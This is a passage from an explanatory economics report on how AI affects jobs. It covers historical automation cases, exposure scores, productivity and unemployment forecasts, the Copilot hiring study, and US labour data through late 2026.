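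Using the Dutch data, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) found in *Firm-Level Automation* that firms that automate add jobs faster than other firms, but that their employment growth slows markedly around the time they automate. A simple comparison of the two groups is therefore misleading, because growing firms may be the ones that can afford to automate.

### Telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, then introduced dial telephones and mechanical switches, one city at a time. Each city's changeover took minutes, after two or three years of preparation.

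*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares about 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched to dial telephone service by 1940. When a city switched, the number of young operators there immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. This eliminated nearly 2 percent of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group from which AT&T mostly recruited. Many more than 2 percent lost a possible first job, because up to 40 percent of operators left each year and AT&T had to keep replacing them.

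Feigenbaum and Gross traced the women who already worked as operators to the next census, ten years later. Many had married and changed their names by then, so the researchers used family trees that genealogists had put online to find them. They compared the operators with similar working women in the same neighbourhoods, and with operators in cities that had not changed over.

Operators over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all ten years later. Among operators of any age who still worked, the changeover raised the chance of being in a lower-paying occupation by about 10 percentage points.

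Women who reached working age after the changeover did much better. They were as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts, although the margin of error is wide, and a loss as large as the number of operator jobs that disappeared is unlikely but possible. More of them became typists and secretaries, who earned about as much as operators, or waitresses, who earned less. The youngest more often went into restaurants. Feigenbaum and Gross found no general fall in wages, but could not rule out a fall of 10 percent.

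Telephone companies usually raised their prices after a changeover, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone per year, so the new jobs did not come from the productivity effect. Dialling was so-so automation, the kind that should threaten labour most. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for young women once the telephone company stopped hiring so many of them. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor, for example, might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients.

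This is unusually direct evidence that automation can lead employers to create new work, but they did not do so everywhere. In the cities that suffered most in the early years of the Great Depression, changeovers reduced employment. Employers are unlikely to create new jobs when they can't sell what they already produce.

### Bank tellers

Cash machines took over one of the main tasks of bank tellers, yet the number of tellers in the United States held up for decades. James Bessen's 2015 article *Toil and Technology* explains why. An average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 but only 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks increased the number of urban branches by 43 percent. Tellers also spent more time on customer relationships and less on counting cash.

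With 65 percent as many tellers per branch and 143 percent as many branches, the number of urban tellers would be

0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93,

or 93 percent of what it was. The new branches therefore made up for most of the loss, but not quite all of it. Some of them would probably have opened anyway, because lawmakers lifted restrictions on branch banking during the same period.

The number of tellers then fell from about 550,000 in 2010 to about 350,000 in the early 2020s, as customers moved to online and mobile banking and banks closed branches. Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, but banking apps gave customers much less reason to visit them. As in the support-centre example, employment fell only once machines could do most of the work, rather than part of it.

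### New work since 1940

David Autor and co-authors linked eight decades of new job titles to census records and found that three in five American jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940, as Montes-Rojas and colleagues explain. Because the finding is based on job titles, and many new titles are specialised versions of old ones, it overstates how much entirely new kinds of work appeared. Feigenbaum and Gross give the example of "medical stenographer", which was once a new title although neither stenography nor note-taking was new. This matters little to the person who gets such a job, since it still pays a wage.

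This finding also doesn't show that new work arrives quickly. If three in five workers had new titles after 78 years, the share of workers with old titles shrank by an average of about 1.2 percent a year. At that pace, new titles take about nine years to account for a tenth of employment.

The spread of new job titles since 1940 also doesn't show that displaced workers get the new jobs. US employment grew from under 50 million in 1940 to over 150 million in 2018. The two-fifths of workers who still had old titles in 2018 made up more than 60 million people, more than the entire workforce of 1940. In principle, newcomers to the labour market could have filled every new job. The case of telephone operators suggests that something like this can happen, since later cohorts found new work while many of the older operators did not. Autor and co-authors also found that new work since 1980 has mostly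 been in well-paid professions, and to a lesser extent in low-paid services. A clerk who loses her job may not qualify for professional work or want a low-paid service job.

### How chatbots differ

AT&T took decades to automate its switchboards. The basic technology dated from the 1880s, according to Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. Dial telephones made up 32 percent of the company's network in 1930 and 60 percent in 1940, and it kept its last switchboards for local calls until 1978. In a later draft, Feigenbaum and Gross explain that call switching was hard to change because it was tied to nearly everything else the company did.

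The delay gave workers some time to adjust. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in 1924, but Lowell, ten miles away, not until 1939. An operator who lost her job in Lawrence could in principle have done the same work in Lowell for another fourteen years, whereas a company can introduce a chatbot in both towns on the same day.

AI tools are already spreading faster than dial telephones did. Raymond and Dillon studied 5,414 multinational firms that used the software platform GitHub, and 62 percent of them had adopted its AI coding assistant within two and a half years of its launch for businesses. Giving programmers an assistant is a much smaller step than replacing a switchboard, so jobs will not necessarily disappear at the same speed.

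Software is also cheaper to copy than robots. Someone has to build each robot, and according to Acemoglu and Restrepo, about two-thirds of its cost goes to local specialists who install, program and maintain it. An AI company can serve another customer with the same model, paying mainly for computing power. The customer still has to fit the model into its business, which can be slow. In large firms, legal, security and purchasing staff all have to approve new software before anyone can use it.

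Earlier machines did a narrow range of tasks. The car industry used 38 percent of industrial robots, and a telephone switch only connected calls. People who lost such work, or never got it, could go into offices and business services. Chatbots can write letters, keep records and produce computer code, so they compete for many of the jobs that took in workers after earlier automation. Restaurant work is less exposed to chatbots, but it was the worse-paid alternative for young women who could no longer become telephone operators.

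The new jobs may also be less secure this time. A telephone switch could not take notes for a doctor in the 1930s, so that work needed a person, but AI can now transcribe and summarise a doctor's conversations. We cannot infer from the earlier cases how many new tasks will stay human, because none of the machines in them could do the new work that followed.

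## Exposure scores and forecasts of job loss

Past automation is a poor guide to which work AI will take over, so many researchers examine the work people do today instead. They give each occupation an exposure score, an estimate of how much of its work current AI can do or speed up. These scores don't predict how many jobs will be lost, though people often read them that way.

### How to score an occupation

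*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced exposure scores that many later studies reuse. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Human raters and GPT-4 judged 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of what people do in about a thousand occupations. A task is directly exposed if a chatbot could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse, and indirectly exposed if that would require building more software around the model.

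Suppose an occupation has four equally important tasks, of which one is directly exposed to the chatbot, two are indirectly exposed through extra software and one is not exposed. Its score is 25 percent if only direct exposure counts, 75 percent if indirect exposure counts in full, and 50 percent if indirect exposure counts for half, which is the version Eloundou and colleagues mostly use.

The results depend heavily on how exposure scores count extra software used with a chatbot. About 3 percent of US workers have more than half of their tasks exposed to a chatbot alone, compared with 19 percent if extra software counts for half and up to 49 percent if it counts in full. In the version published in *Science* in 2024, *GPTs are GPTs* gives a range from 1.8 percent to just over 46 percent of jobs. Much of the extra software was hypothetical in 2023, but AI agents are software of this kind,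 so the higher figures are more relevant now.

The raters knew language models well but not most of the occupations. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, tried to fix this by asking workers about their own fields. For *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) had 1,640 people in Poland rate how far AI could automate tasks from their broad occupational group, on a scale from 0 to 1. Experts then reviewed some of the ratings, and two AI models generated compromise scores. Workers gave welding 0.43, but the experts gave it 0.05 because a chatbot cannot do the physical work, and the final score was 0.05. For drawing up a household budget, the experts raised the workers' score from 0.37 to 0.64.

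Gmyrek and colleagues also looked at how much the scores vary within an occupation. Their highest category requires an average score of at least 0.6, and a task one standard deviation below that average must still score at least 0.5. One in four workers worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure, but only 3.3 percent are in the highest category, which consists largely of clerical jobs. In high-income countries, that category includes 9.6 percent of employed women and 3.5 percent of employed men.

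These two studies estimate what AI could do. In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic proposed a measure of what people actually use it for, called observed exposure. A task counts only if it is feasible according to the scores of Eloundou and colleagues and appears often enough in work-related use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It gets full weight if Claude does it with little human involvement and half weight if Claude helps a person do it. The researchers then average across tasks, weighting each by its share of the working day.

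In computer and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but observed exposure is 33 percent. Computer programmers have the highest score of any occupation, at 75 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero. Some of the gap comes from laws, missing software or the need for a person to check the result. Authorising drug refills, for example, is fully exposed in theory, but the researchers never saw Claude do it. They could not see how people use other companies' models, so the true gap is probably smaller.

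### From exposed tasks to lost jobs

Eloundou and colleagues make clear that exposure does not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. Even when the time savings are real, their effect on jobs depends on demand, as with the translation agency. If half of an office worker's week goes to exposed tasks and AI halves the time they take, a firm with 100 such workers could do the same work with 75 of them, or a third more work with all 100. With a score of 50 percent, the firm could therefore cut 25 jobs if demand stays the same, keep all 100 workers if demand grows by a third, or hire more if it grows further.

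*The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) identifies two main criticisms of exposure scores. One is about how researchers combine task scores into a score for a whole occupation. If every task in a job depends on the others, an employer may still need the worker until AI can handle all of them, so an average score is of little use. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, used the Eloundou ratings to estimate that AI could do only about 1 percent of US jobs entirely, without significant oversight. It found no potential for substitution in 29 percent of jobs.

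Job losses could exceed that 1 percent, because employers can reorganise work, as the shop in Tawil's example did when it replaced cashiers with kiosks.

The other criticism is that people may not use AI for everything it can do. Observed exposure partly addresses this, and it also fits official job projections slightly better than the theoretical scores do. Anthropic reports that for every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 points less employment growth between 2024 and 2034. An occupation as exposed as programming would then grow by about 4.5 points less over the decade than one with no exposure. The theoretical scores show no such relationship. This is weak support, though, because the Bureau's past projections have predicted little more than extending existing trends would have.

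Exposure scores are still useful because even a rough ranking lets researchers sort occupations into more and less exposed groups and then follow those groups in payroll records.

### The 47 percent and the 9 percent

Earlier estimates of automation risk varied widely depending on the method. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the figure at 9 percent across 21 countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

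Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations, so all bookkeepers got the same, very high risk of automation. Technology experts judged whether machines could do 70 of the occupations, and an algorithm extended these judgments to about 700. Arntz and co-authors used a survey in which individual workers described what they did. Many bookkeepers reported working in teams or dealing with people face to face, which made their particular jobs harder to automate.

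In a later paper, Arntz and co-authors isolated the effect of this difference. They found that 38 percent of US jobs were at high risk when they ignored variation within occupations, and 9 percent when they included it. Most of the gap between the two famous estimates thus comes from whether one rates occupations or the tasks of individual workers.

US unemployment was above 7 percent in 2013 and 4.0 percent in late 2026. This fall does not refute Frey and Osborne, because they estimated what machines could do, not how many people would be out of work, and their two decades are not over. But their ranking of occupations is out of date. They found that low-paid jobs were most at risk, while Eloundou and colleagues found that better-paid jobs tend to be more exposed to language models. Arntz and co-authors' 9 percent estimate is also out of date, because it builds on the same expert judgments.

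Economists have also overestimated job losses from other causes. Anthropic's researchers cite a prominent study that classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to being moved abroad. A decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used exposure scores to forecast productivity. In his formula, a version of Hulten's theorem, the productivity gain for the whole economy equals the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

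The working paper of April 2024 takes about 20 percent of work as exposed, based on the Eloundou ratings. Of this, 23 percent would be profitable to automate within ten years, a figure from research on computer vision, which is software that interprets images. That leaves 4.6 percent of work. Two early experiments with AI assistants suggest an average saving of 27 percent on labour costs, and labour makes up about 57 percent of all costs. The result is

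0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007,

or 0.7 percent more output from the same labour and capital after ten years. Acemoglu then lowered this to about 0.55 percent, because the experiments covered tasks that are fairly easy for AI to learn. GDP would grow by somewhat more, 1 to 1.5 percent, as Lichtenberg reported in June 2026.

A small productivity gain does not necessarily benefit workers. If AI took over 4.6 percent of people's work outright and raised output by only about 1 percent, the simple task model described earlier implies that the total wage bill would fall by 3 to 4 percent, which would make this a case of so-so automation. The wage bill would fall less if AI assisted workers with some of that work instead, as it did in the two experiments.

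Researchers who use the same formula as Acemoglu but different inputs get very different results. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares his forecast with a much higher one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel and traces the difference to their assumptions. *AI Economics* (2026) contrasts Acemoglu's 0.06 percentage points of extra productivity growth per year with the 0.7 to 1.8 points that Anthropic derived from records of how people use Claude.

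Newer models have clearly made the cost saving larger. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) describes experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, in which each year of progress in AI models cut the time per task by a further 8 percent. From this, the paper forecasts a productivity gain of about 20 percent over a decade. Larger savings per task cannot produce such a gain unless AI also does a much larger share of all work. Even if AI cut labour costs to zero on Acemoglu's 4.6 percent of work, the gain would be only 0.046 × 0.57, or 2.6 percent.

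Agents may well have increased the share of work that is exposed. Eloundou and colleagues gave half weight to exposure that depends on additional software, which includes agents. Giving it full weight raises the average exposure of an occupation from 30 to 46 percent in their human ratings. The estimate that 23 percent of exposed work is profitable to automate is probably the weakest input, since a computer vision system often has to be built for one particular workplace, while many employers can rent the same agent. Suppose that 30 percent of work is exposed, half of that is profitable to automate, and labour costs on it fall by half. The formula then gives 4.3 percent, about six times the original result, and AI affects 15 percent of all work.

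Acemoglu has not changed his forecast much. In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, a July 2026 essay that Huxiu (2026) published in Chinese, he expects AI to be able to fully replace less than 5 percent of work in the next ten years. He thinks agents supplement particular tasks rather than take over jobs, and gives the example of an X-ray technician who does 30 different tasks, according to Digital Today. A revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites an October 2026 interview in which he conceded that agents had arrived faster than he expected, but maintained that businesses were slow to use them. His forecast now depends mainly on adoption being slow and costly.

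### Forecasts of unemployment

The best-known warning is Amodei's prediction, made to the news site Axios in May 2025, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. He added that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Later accounts sometimes drop the words "entry-level". In SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, for instance, Stanford economists describe the warning as covering half of white-collar jobs, a much larger claim.

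The warning assumes that AI will keep improving quickly and that employers will use it to replace people. So far, unemployment has stayed far below 10 percent, and since 2022 it has risen no faster among the workers most exposed to AI than among the least exposed, according to SIEPR. The fastest version of the forecast was therefore wrong, but the five-year version, which runs until May 2030, could still come true.

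The warning's two predictions are hard to reconcile. An increase in unemployment from 4 to 10 percent means another 6 percent of the labour force is out of work. If this came from losing half of entry-level office jobs, and nobody found other work, those jobs would have to employ about an eighth of the labour force. For unemployment to reach 20 percent, they would have to employ almost a third. The upper figure therefore seems to require heavy losses among experienced workers too, or a slump in spending that destroys other jobs. For comparison, Anthropic's own researchers calculate that laying off everyone in the most exposed tenth of workers would raise US unemployment from 4 to 13 percent.

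In August 2025, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs forecast a far milder transition, in which wide adoption of AI would displace 6 to 7 percent of US workers but raise unemployment by only about half a percentage point while they looked for new jobs. Unemployment would rise by roughly that much if the losses were spread over ten years and each person took nine months to find work. If the same number of people lost their jobs in a single year, it would rise by almost 5 points, even if finding work still took nine months. Goldman Sachs and Amodei therefore disagree partly about how quickly people will lose their jobs.

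Economists have not settled on either view, and most answers to the May 2026 poll were "uncertain". The poll did not include a numerical forecast, so nobody will be able to check its answers against the outcome as they can with Amodei's forecast.

Acemoglu's optimism about jobs is also conditional. If AI companies achieve artificial general intelligence, he expects "goodbye to shared prosperity, goodbye to jobs", The Logic reported. He and Amodei agree more about how such a system would affect employment than about how soon anyone will build and deploy one.

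## Experiments and natural experiments inside firms

Forecasts of job losses depend on how much faster people work with AI and on what employers do with the time saved. Researchers can measure the speed-up by giving AI to some workers and not others. They can rarely do this with whole companies, so there is much less evidence on how employers respond.

### Trials with individual workers

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports a trial run within three months of ChatGPT's release. Noy and Zhang paid 453 college-educated professionals, such as marketers, grant writers and managers, to write press releases, short reports and delicate emails. Each person did two tasks, and a random half could use ChatGPT for the second. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the texts without knowing who had used ChatGPT.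 Access to it cut the average time by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent.

People who had done badly on the first task improved most. Those who wrote well the first time were less likely to stand out again if they had ChatGPT (the correlation between the two grades was 0.14 with it and 0.41 without). This was largely because ChatGPT did the writing. A third of the people with access said they handed in its first answer unedited, and most of the others changed little. Their grades were no higher than those for raw ChatGPT text. Noy and Zhang thought it unclear whether this pointed to substitution or augmentation.

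In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied customer support workers at a large software company that gave them an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies, which workers could use, edit or ignore. Only two people ran the training sessions, so workers on the same team got the assistant at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. This staggered rollout allowed a difference-in-differences comparison using data on 5,172 workers.

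The assistant increased the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average. The least skilled fifth of workers improved by 36 percent, while the most skilled fifth got no faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

These workers followed only about 38 percent of the AI's suggestions, and when the software broke down they still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they were doing more than copying. The AI's developers had trained it to favour the way the company's best workers wrote, so novices probably learned some of those workers' methods from it. The best workers had less to learn. In a similar trial at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, the weakest fifth of support workers followed the AI's suggestions 39 percent of the time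 and the strongest fifth only 18 percent, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026).

Workers in the same job usually have similar schooling, so these trials can't show whether AI makes education matter less. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, tested this with 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants answered an email from a fictional boss by identifying a business's problem and proposing a solution. A randomly chosen group could use a chatbot.

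People with more education scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than people with less when neither group had the chatbot, and 0.14 higher when both did. The less educated group with the chatbot did much better than the more educated group without it. Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. The education gap was 0.20 standard deviations among people who had used the chatbot earlier and 0.30 among those who had not. The chatbot had therefore removed about three quarters of the gap in the work people handed in, but only about a third of the gap in what they could do alone.

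Novices do not always gain the most. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones. They also cite an experiment in Kenya, where AI advice helped entrepreneurs who were already doing well and hurt those who were doing badly. Entrepreneurs have to judge which advice to follow, and that may be harder than sending a customer a suggested reply.

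### Why output per worker does not give the number of workers

As with the translation agency, a 15 percent gain per worker could lead to fewer jobs or more output, depending on demand. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention that the software company might also hire more novices, because novices now become useful sooner, or invest in AI that replaces them. The researchers had no data on wages, total demand for labour or the skills of new hires.

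The effect on pay is just as uncertain. Noy and Zhang ask whether a company that uses ChatGPT to write advertisements will want one senior manager to direct it or ten juniors to write prompts and edit the results. If only an expert can spot the AI's mistakes, experts may earn more. If basic knowledge is enough, many more people can do the job, and pay may fall even though each of them produces more. The Argentine results make the second outcome plausible for general office work.

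A trial also holds constant who does the task, which a manager could change. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a trial at Alibaba in August 2024, in which an AI agent handled some customer chats itself while support workers supervised it and dealt with the remaining chats. The trial involved 647 workers and lasted 17 days, and the company gave the system to all its support workers the next day. Seventeen days may be enough to measure speed and quality, but not to see how many people the company hires once the agent is in general use.

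### A natural experiment with contract dates

Ideally, researchers would give AI to randomly chosen companies and track whom they hired. Raymond and Dillon approximated this using sales records from GitHub, a platform where companies store and review computer code. The 5,414 firms they studied employ 38 percent of US programmers. All of these firms already used GitHub in January 2023, when it launched the business version of GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code and answers questions about it. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

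A simple comparison of firms that bought Copilot with firms that did not would be misleading, as with the Dutch firms that automated. The buyers were more than twice as large on average, and their workforces had grown about twice as fast in the year before the launch. Such a comparison can even give opposite answers depending on whether one measures hiring or workforce size. Relative to other firms, the buyers' hiring of technical workers (those who build, test, run and secure software) fell by about 10 percent after ChatGPT's release, but their technical workforce grew by about 7 percent because they had hired so many people earlier.

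The same problem may explain a result in *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* (Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues, 2026). Firms with Copilot were 3 to 5 percent more likely to hire software engineers in a given month, mainly at entry level.

Raymond and Dillon got around this by using the dates of contract reviews. About once a year, each firm meets GitHub's sales staff to review its existing contract. The review is a convenient time to consider Copilot because it brings together the lawyers, security staff and buyers who must approve new software. The firms had fixed their review dates before Copilot went on sale, so a firm due for review in February got this opportunity months before one due in October, for reasons that probably had little to do with its hiring plans. A year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely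 to have Copilot than firms that had not yet had a review.

They were also hiring 7.6 percent fewer technical workers per month. This figure averages over all reviewed firms, including those that would have bought Copilot anyway and those that still had not bought it. If reviews affected hiring only by leading firms to buy Copilot, the whole decline came from the roughly one firm in five that bought it because of the review, and hiring at those firms fell by several times as much.

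To estimate this larger fall, Raymond and Dillon divide the effect on hiring by the effect on adoption. They use quarterly data and measure hiring in logarithms. Four quarters after a review, log hiring was 0.073 lower and the share of firms with Copilot was 0.215 higher, which gives

−0.073 / 0.215 = −0.34.

A change of −0.34 in log hiring is a 29 percent fall. A firm that used to hire 55 technical workers a quarter, the sample average, would hire 39.

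The 29 percent estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 61 percent to a rise of about 9 percent. The 7.6 percent estimate is more precise, but its interval still runs from less than 1 percent to about 14 percent. The study is therefore better evidence that Copilot reduced hiring than of the size of the reduction.

### Fewer hires but no wave of departures

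Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in the number of technical workers who left, whether they resigned or lost their jobs, though an increase of up to about 12 percent remains possible. Firms also advertised about 14 percent fewer technical openings but did not take longer to fill them. The 14 percent figure is imprecise, but these results suggest that firms wanted to hire fewer people, not that they had trouble finding them.

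The total number of technical workers did not change detectably either, which is unsurprising after only a year. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month. Hiring 7.6 percent fewer people means 16 fewer hires over a year, equal to 2 percent of the technical workforce.

### Novices gain most, but firms hire fewer of them

To find out which jobs were affected, Raymond and Dillon used job descriptions to estimate the share of each role that consisted of coding, which ranged from 47 percent for software engineers to 5 percent for design engineers. Hiring fell in junior positions that involved a lot of coding. It did not fall significantly more in roles with more coding overall, or in junior positions as a whole. An exposure score that gives every software engineer the same number would not show this pattern.

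Among firms that bought Copilot because of their review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent, though the confidence interval just includes zero. Hiring of experienced software engineers did not detectably fall. Before Copilot, 72 percent of junior technical hires went into the coding-heavy roles. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot reduces this share to 52 percent.

It seems odd that firms would want fewer novices, because novices usually gain most from AI, including in programming. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, in which an AI coding assistant increased the number of completed tasks by 26 percent, with larger gains for less experienced developers.

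One reason may be that AI also makes it easier for senior staff to do without junior colleagues. Suppose a junior programmer needs ten hours to write a piece of routine code, and a senior colleague spends two hours explaining the task and checking the result. With an AI assistant, the junior needs only six hours. But the senior can now use the assistant to write the code in two hours, the same time it takes to explain the task and check the junior's work. The firm therefore has no reason to give the junior the task, even though she has become two-thirds more productive.

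Raymond and Dillon could not see who did which tasks, so they cannot confirm that this happened. They also suggest that Copilot may save more labour on the tasks juniors usually do, and that coding is easier to separate from the rest of the job for juniors than for senior engineers, who also design systems and coordinate with other teams. Managers may even have cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do, before it had saved them much work.

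There was an early sign of the problem for novices in the writing trial. ChatGPT raised weak writers' work roughly to the level of its unedited text, which an employer could get without hiring them.

Firms that had a review kept hiring about as many experienced software engineers, but chose more qualified ones. On average, the new hires were 1.3 years further past their bachelor's degree, and the share with a master's or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. The qualifications of junior hires did not change detectably. Firms also hired about 13 percent fewer experienced engineers from outside, while the number of positions they filled internally did not change detectably. In the Argentine experiment, AI made education matter less for doing a task, but here it seems to have made firms more selective in hiring for senior jobs.

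Raymond and Dillon also looked at whether firms moved technical hiring to India, where most already had staff. AI could make engineers there more attractive by helping them with unfamiliar code and easing communication with headquarters. But routine coding that a firm can send abroad may also be easy to automate. Raymond and Dillon found no sign of a shift towards India. The estimated fall in hiring was slightly larger there than in firms' home countries, but the estimates were too imprecise to show a real difference.

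### How far the result reaches

The main threat to this study is that something else at contract reviews, such as setting annual budgets, may have caused the fall in hiring. Raymond and Dillon therefore repeated the analysis with reviews from the year before Copilot's launch and found no significant fall in hiring afterwards. This check is limited because it covers only two quarters after each review, while the decline in the main analysis appeared mainly in the third and fourth.

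A more convincing check is that hiring of accountants did not fall after the reviews, though it probably would have if firms had frozen office hiring in general. Firms with early reviews were larger than those with late ones, but allowing for different trends by firm size and industry hardly changed the results.

Even if Copilot caused the decline, other employers may respond differently. The average firm in the study was 47 years old and had about 8,300 employees. A young company might use cheaper coding to build more products and hire more programmers.

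The data also end in June 2025 and cover one coding tool, which then mainly suggested code and answered questions. AI agents that carry out whole programming tasks could replace more of the work junior programmers do, and perhaps some of the work senior programmers do.

The main results cover only the first year after a review. Firms may hire more juniors again if AI turns out less useful than expected, or if they realise they are running short of people to promote. If AI keeps improving, they may instead cut hiring further.

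The study also does not estimate the effect on the whole economy. Junior programmers who are turned away may find jobs at smaller firms or in other technical roles, and total employment would then fall by less than these estimates suggest. It could also fall by more, if firms with Copilot take customers from competitors that then cut jobs. The study has no data on pay, so it would not detect lower wages for programmers who did find work.

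### Other causes of the hiring slump

Between 2022 and 2024, technical hiring at the firms in the study fell from about 55 to 39 people per quarter. By coincidence, this is also a 29 percent fall, but most of it may have had nothing to do with Copilot. Raymond and Dillon calculate Copilot's contribution under three assumptions. If they apply the average effect of a review to every firm, Copilot explains 10 percent of the decline. If Copilot reduced hiring only at firms that bought it because of their review, it explains 19 percent. If it reduced hiring by the same proportion at every firm that bought it, it still explains only 51 percent, because about half the firms had not bought it by 2024.

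They conclude that other causes account for at least half of the decline. Technical hiring began to fall in March 2022, ten months before Copilot's launch for businesses, and firms that never bought Copilot also cut back sharply. Likely other causes include higher interest rates, a correction after firms overhired during the pandemic, and changes in how software research is taxed.

However, "at least half" is not a strict limit, because firms that bought Copilot without waiting for a review may have cut hiring by more than the others, and some of the remaining decline could be due to other AI tools. But the calculation shows how easily studies that compare occupations, such as the Stanford payroll study of young workers, could attribute a slump in the technology industry to AI.

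## Payroll records, national registers and official statistics

Trials and contract dates can isolate the effect of one AI tool at one set of firms. Payroll records and government statistics cover whole occupations and countries, so they can show whether people are losing work on a large scale. But they make it harder to separate the effect of AI from other influences on hiring.

### Falling unemployment with hardly any new jobs

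The US unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026 even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, as Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Analysts had expected about 90,000 new jobs. The rate first published for November 2025 was 4.6 percent, according to Calculated Risk's *November Employment Report* (2025).

The November unemployment rate comes from a survey of households, while the number of jobs comes from a survey of the payrolls of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), a monthly change in payrolls has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant, so a loss of 6,000 cannot be distinguished from no change. But the fall in unemployment over the year, 0.6 percentage points, is well outside the household survey's margin of error,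 since it amounts to about a million people in a labour force of about 170 million.

Unemployment can fall without many new jobs if the labour force barely grows. If the labour force grows by 200,000 people a month, employers have to add 192,000 jobs a month to keep unemployment at 4 percent, but they don't have to add any if it doesn't grow. Economists call this required increase break-even job growth. Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou, in *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue*, estimate that it peaked at about 250,000 a month in 2023 and was slightly below zero in the last five months of 2025.

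Much of this change comes from immigration. Cheremukhin and colleagues estimate that in 2025, 548,000 more unauthorised immigrants left the United States than arrived. The population is also ageing, and the Economic Policy Institute's *U.S.-born labor force will shrink over the next decade* forecasts that the number of US-born people aged 20 to 64 will fall every year for a decade. A small monthly loss of jobs, which would have been alarming in 2023, is now fairly normal.

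This explanation has a gap because the break-even estimate takes as given the falling share of people who work or look for work. If AI made people give up looking, the break-even number would fall too, and weak hiring would look healthy. Cheremukhin and colleagues say it is hard to tell in real time how much of the decline reflects economic conditions. They calculate that if the share had stayed constant, the break-even number would have been about 30,000 new jobs a month at the end of 2025. Employers added an average of 58,000 a month in the six months to November 2026, according to Berger's *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026), so low unemployment doesn't seem to be mainly the result of people giving up looking for work.

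Rainey also reported that the labour force shrank by a million people over the year, but Berger explains that this number is misleading because the Bureau adopted new population estimates in January 2026 without revising its earlier figures. The reported fall would suggest that many people had given up looking for work, but in an experimental series that revises the earlier figures, the labour force grew by 337,000.

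The unemployment rate doesn't measure pay either. Hourly wages rose by 3 percent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 percent, so the average hour's pay bought less. This could happen if AI were weakening demand for labour, but it also happens when inflation rises faster than wages adjust.

### What a national average can hide

Heather Long, an economist whom Rainey quotes, describes the US labour market as "low hire, low fire". This is fine for people who already have a job they like, but bad for people who need their first one.

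Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in a large payroll sample that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks. If the share is similar nationally, that is about 12 million people. If one in twenty of them lost their job and looked for another, the national unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.35 percentage points. The rate fell by more than that over the past year, so improvement elsewhere could have hidden such a loss.

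Many young people without work would not appear in the unemployment rate. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* found that employment fell more in exposed occupations only among younger workers. This was mainly because fewer people moved into these jobs directly from outside the labour force, as students do when they start work right after graduating, and layoffs played little part.

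Industry figures are also mixed. Professional and business services, which include many office jobs that chatbots could affect, added 269,000 jobs in the year to October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The information industry, which includes publishing and software companies, lost about 33,000 jobs from August through October.

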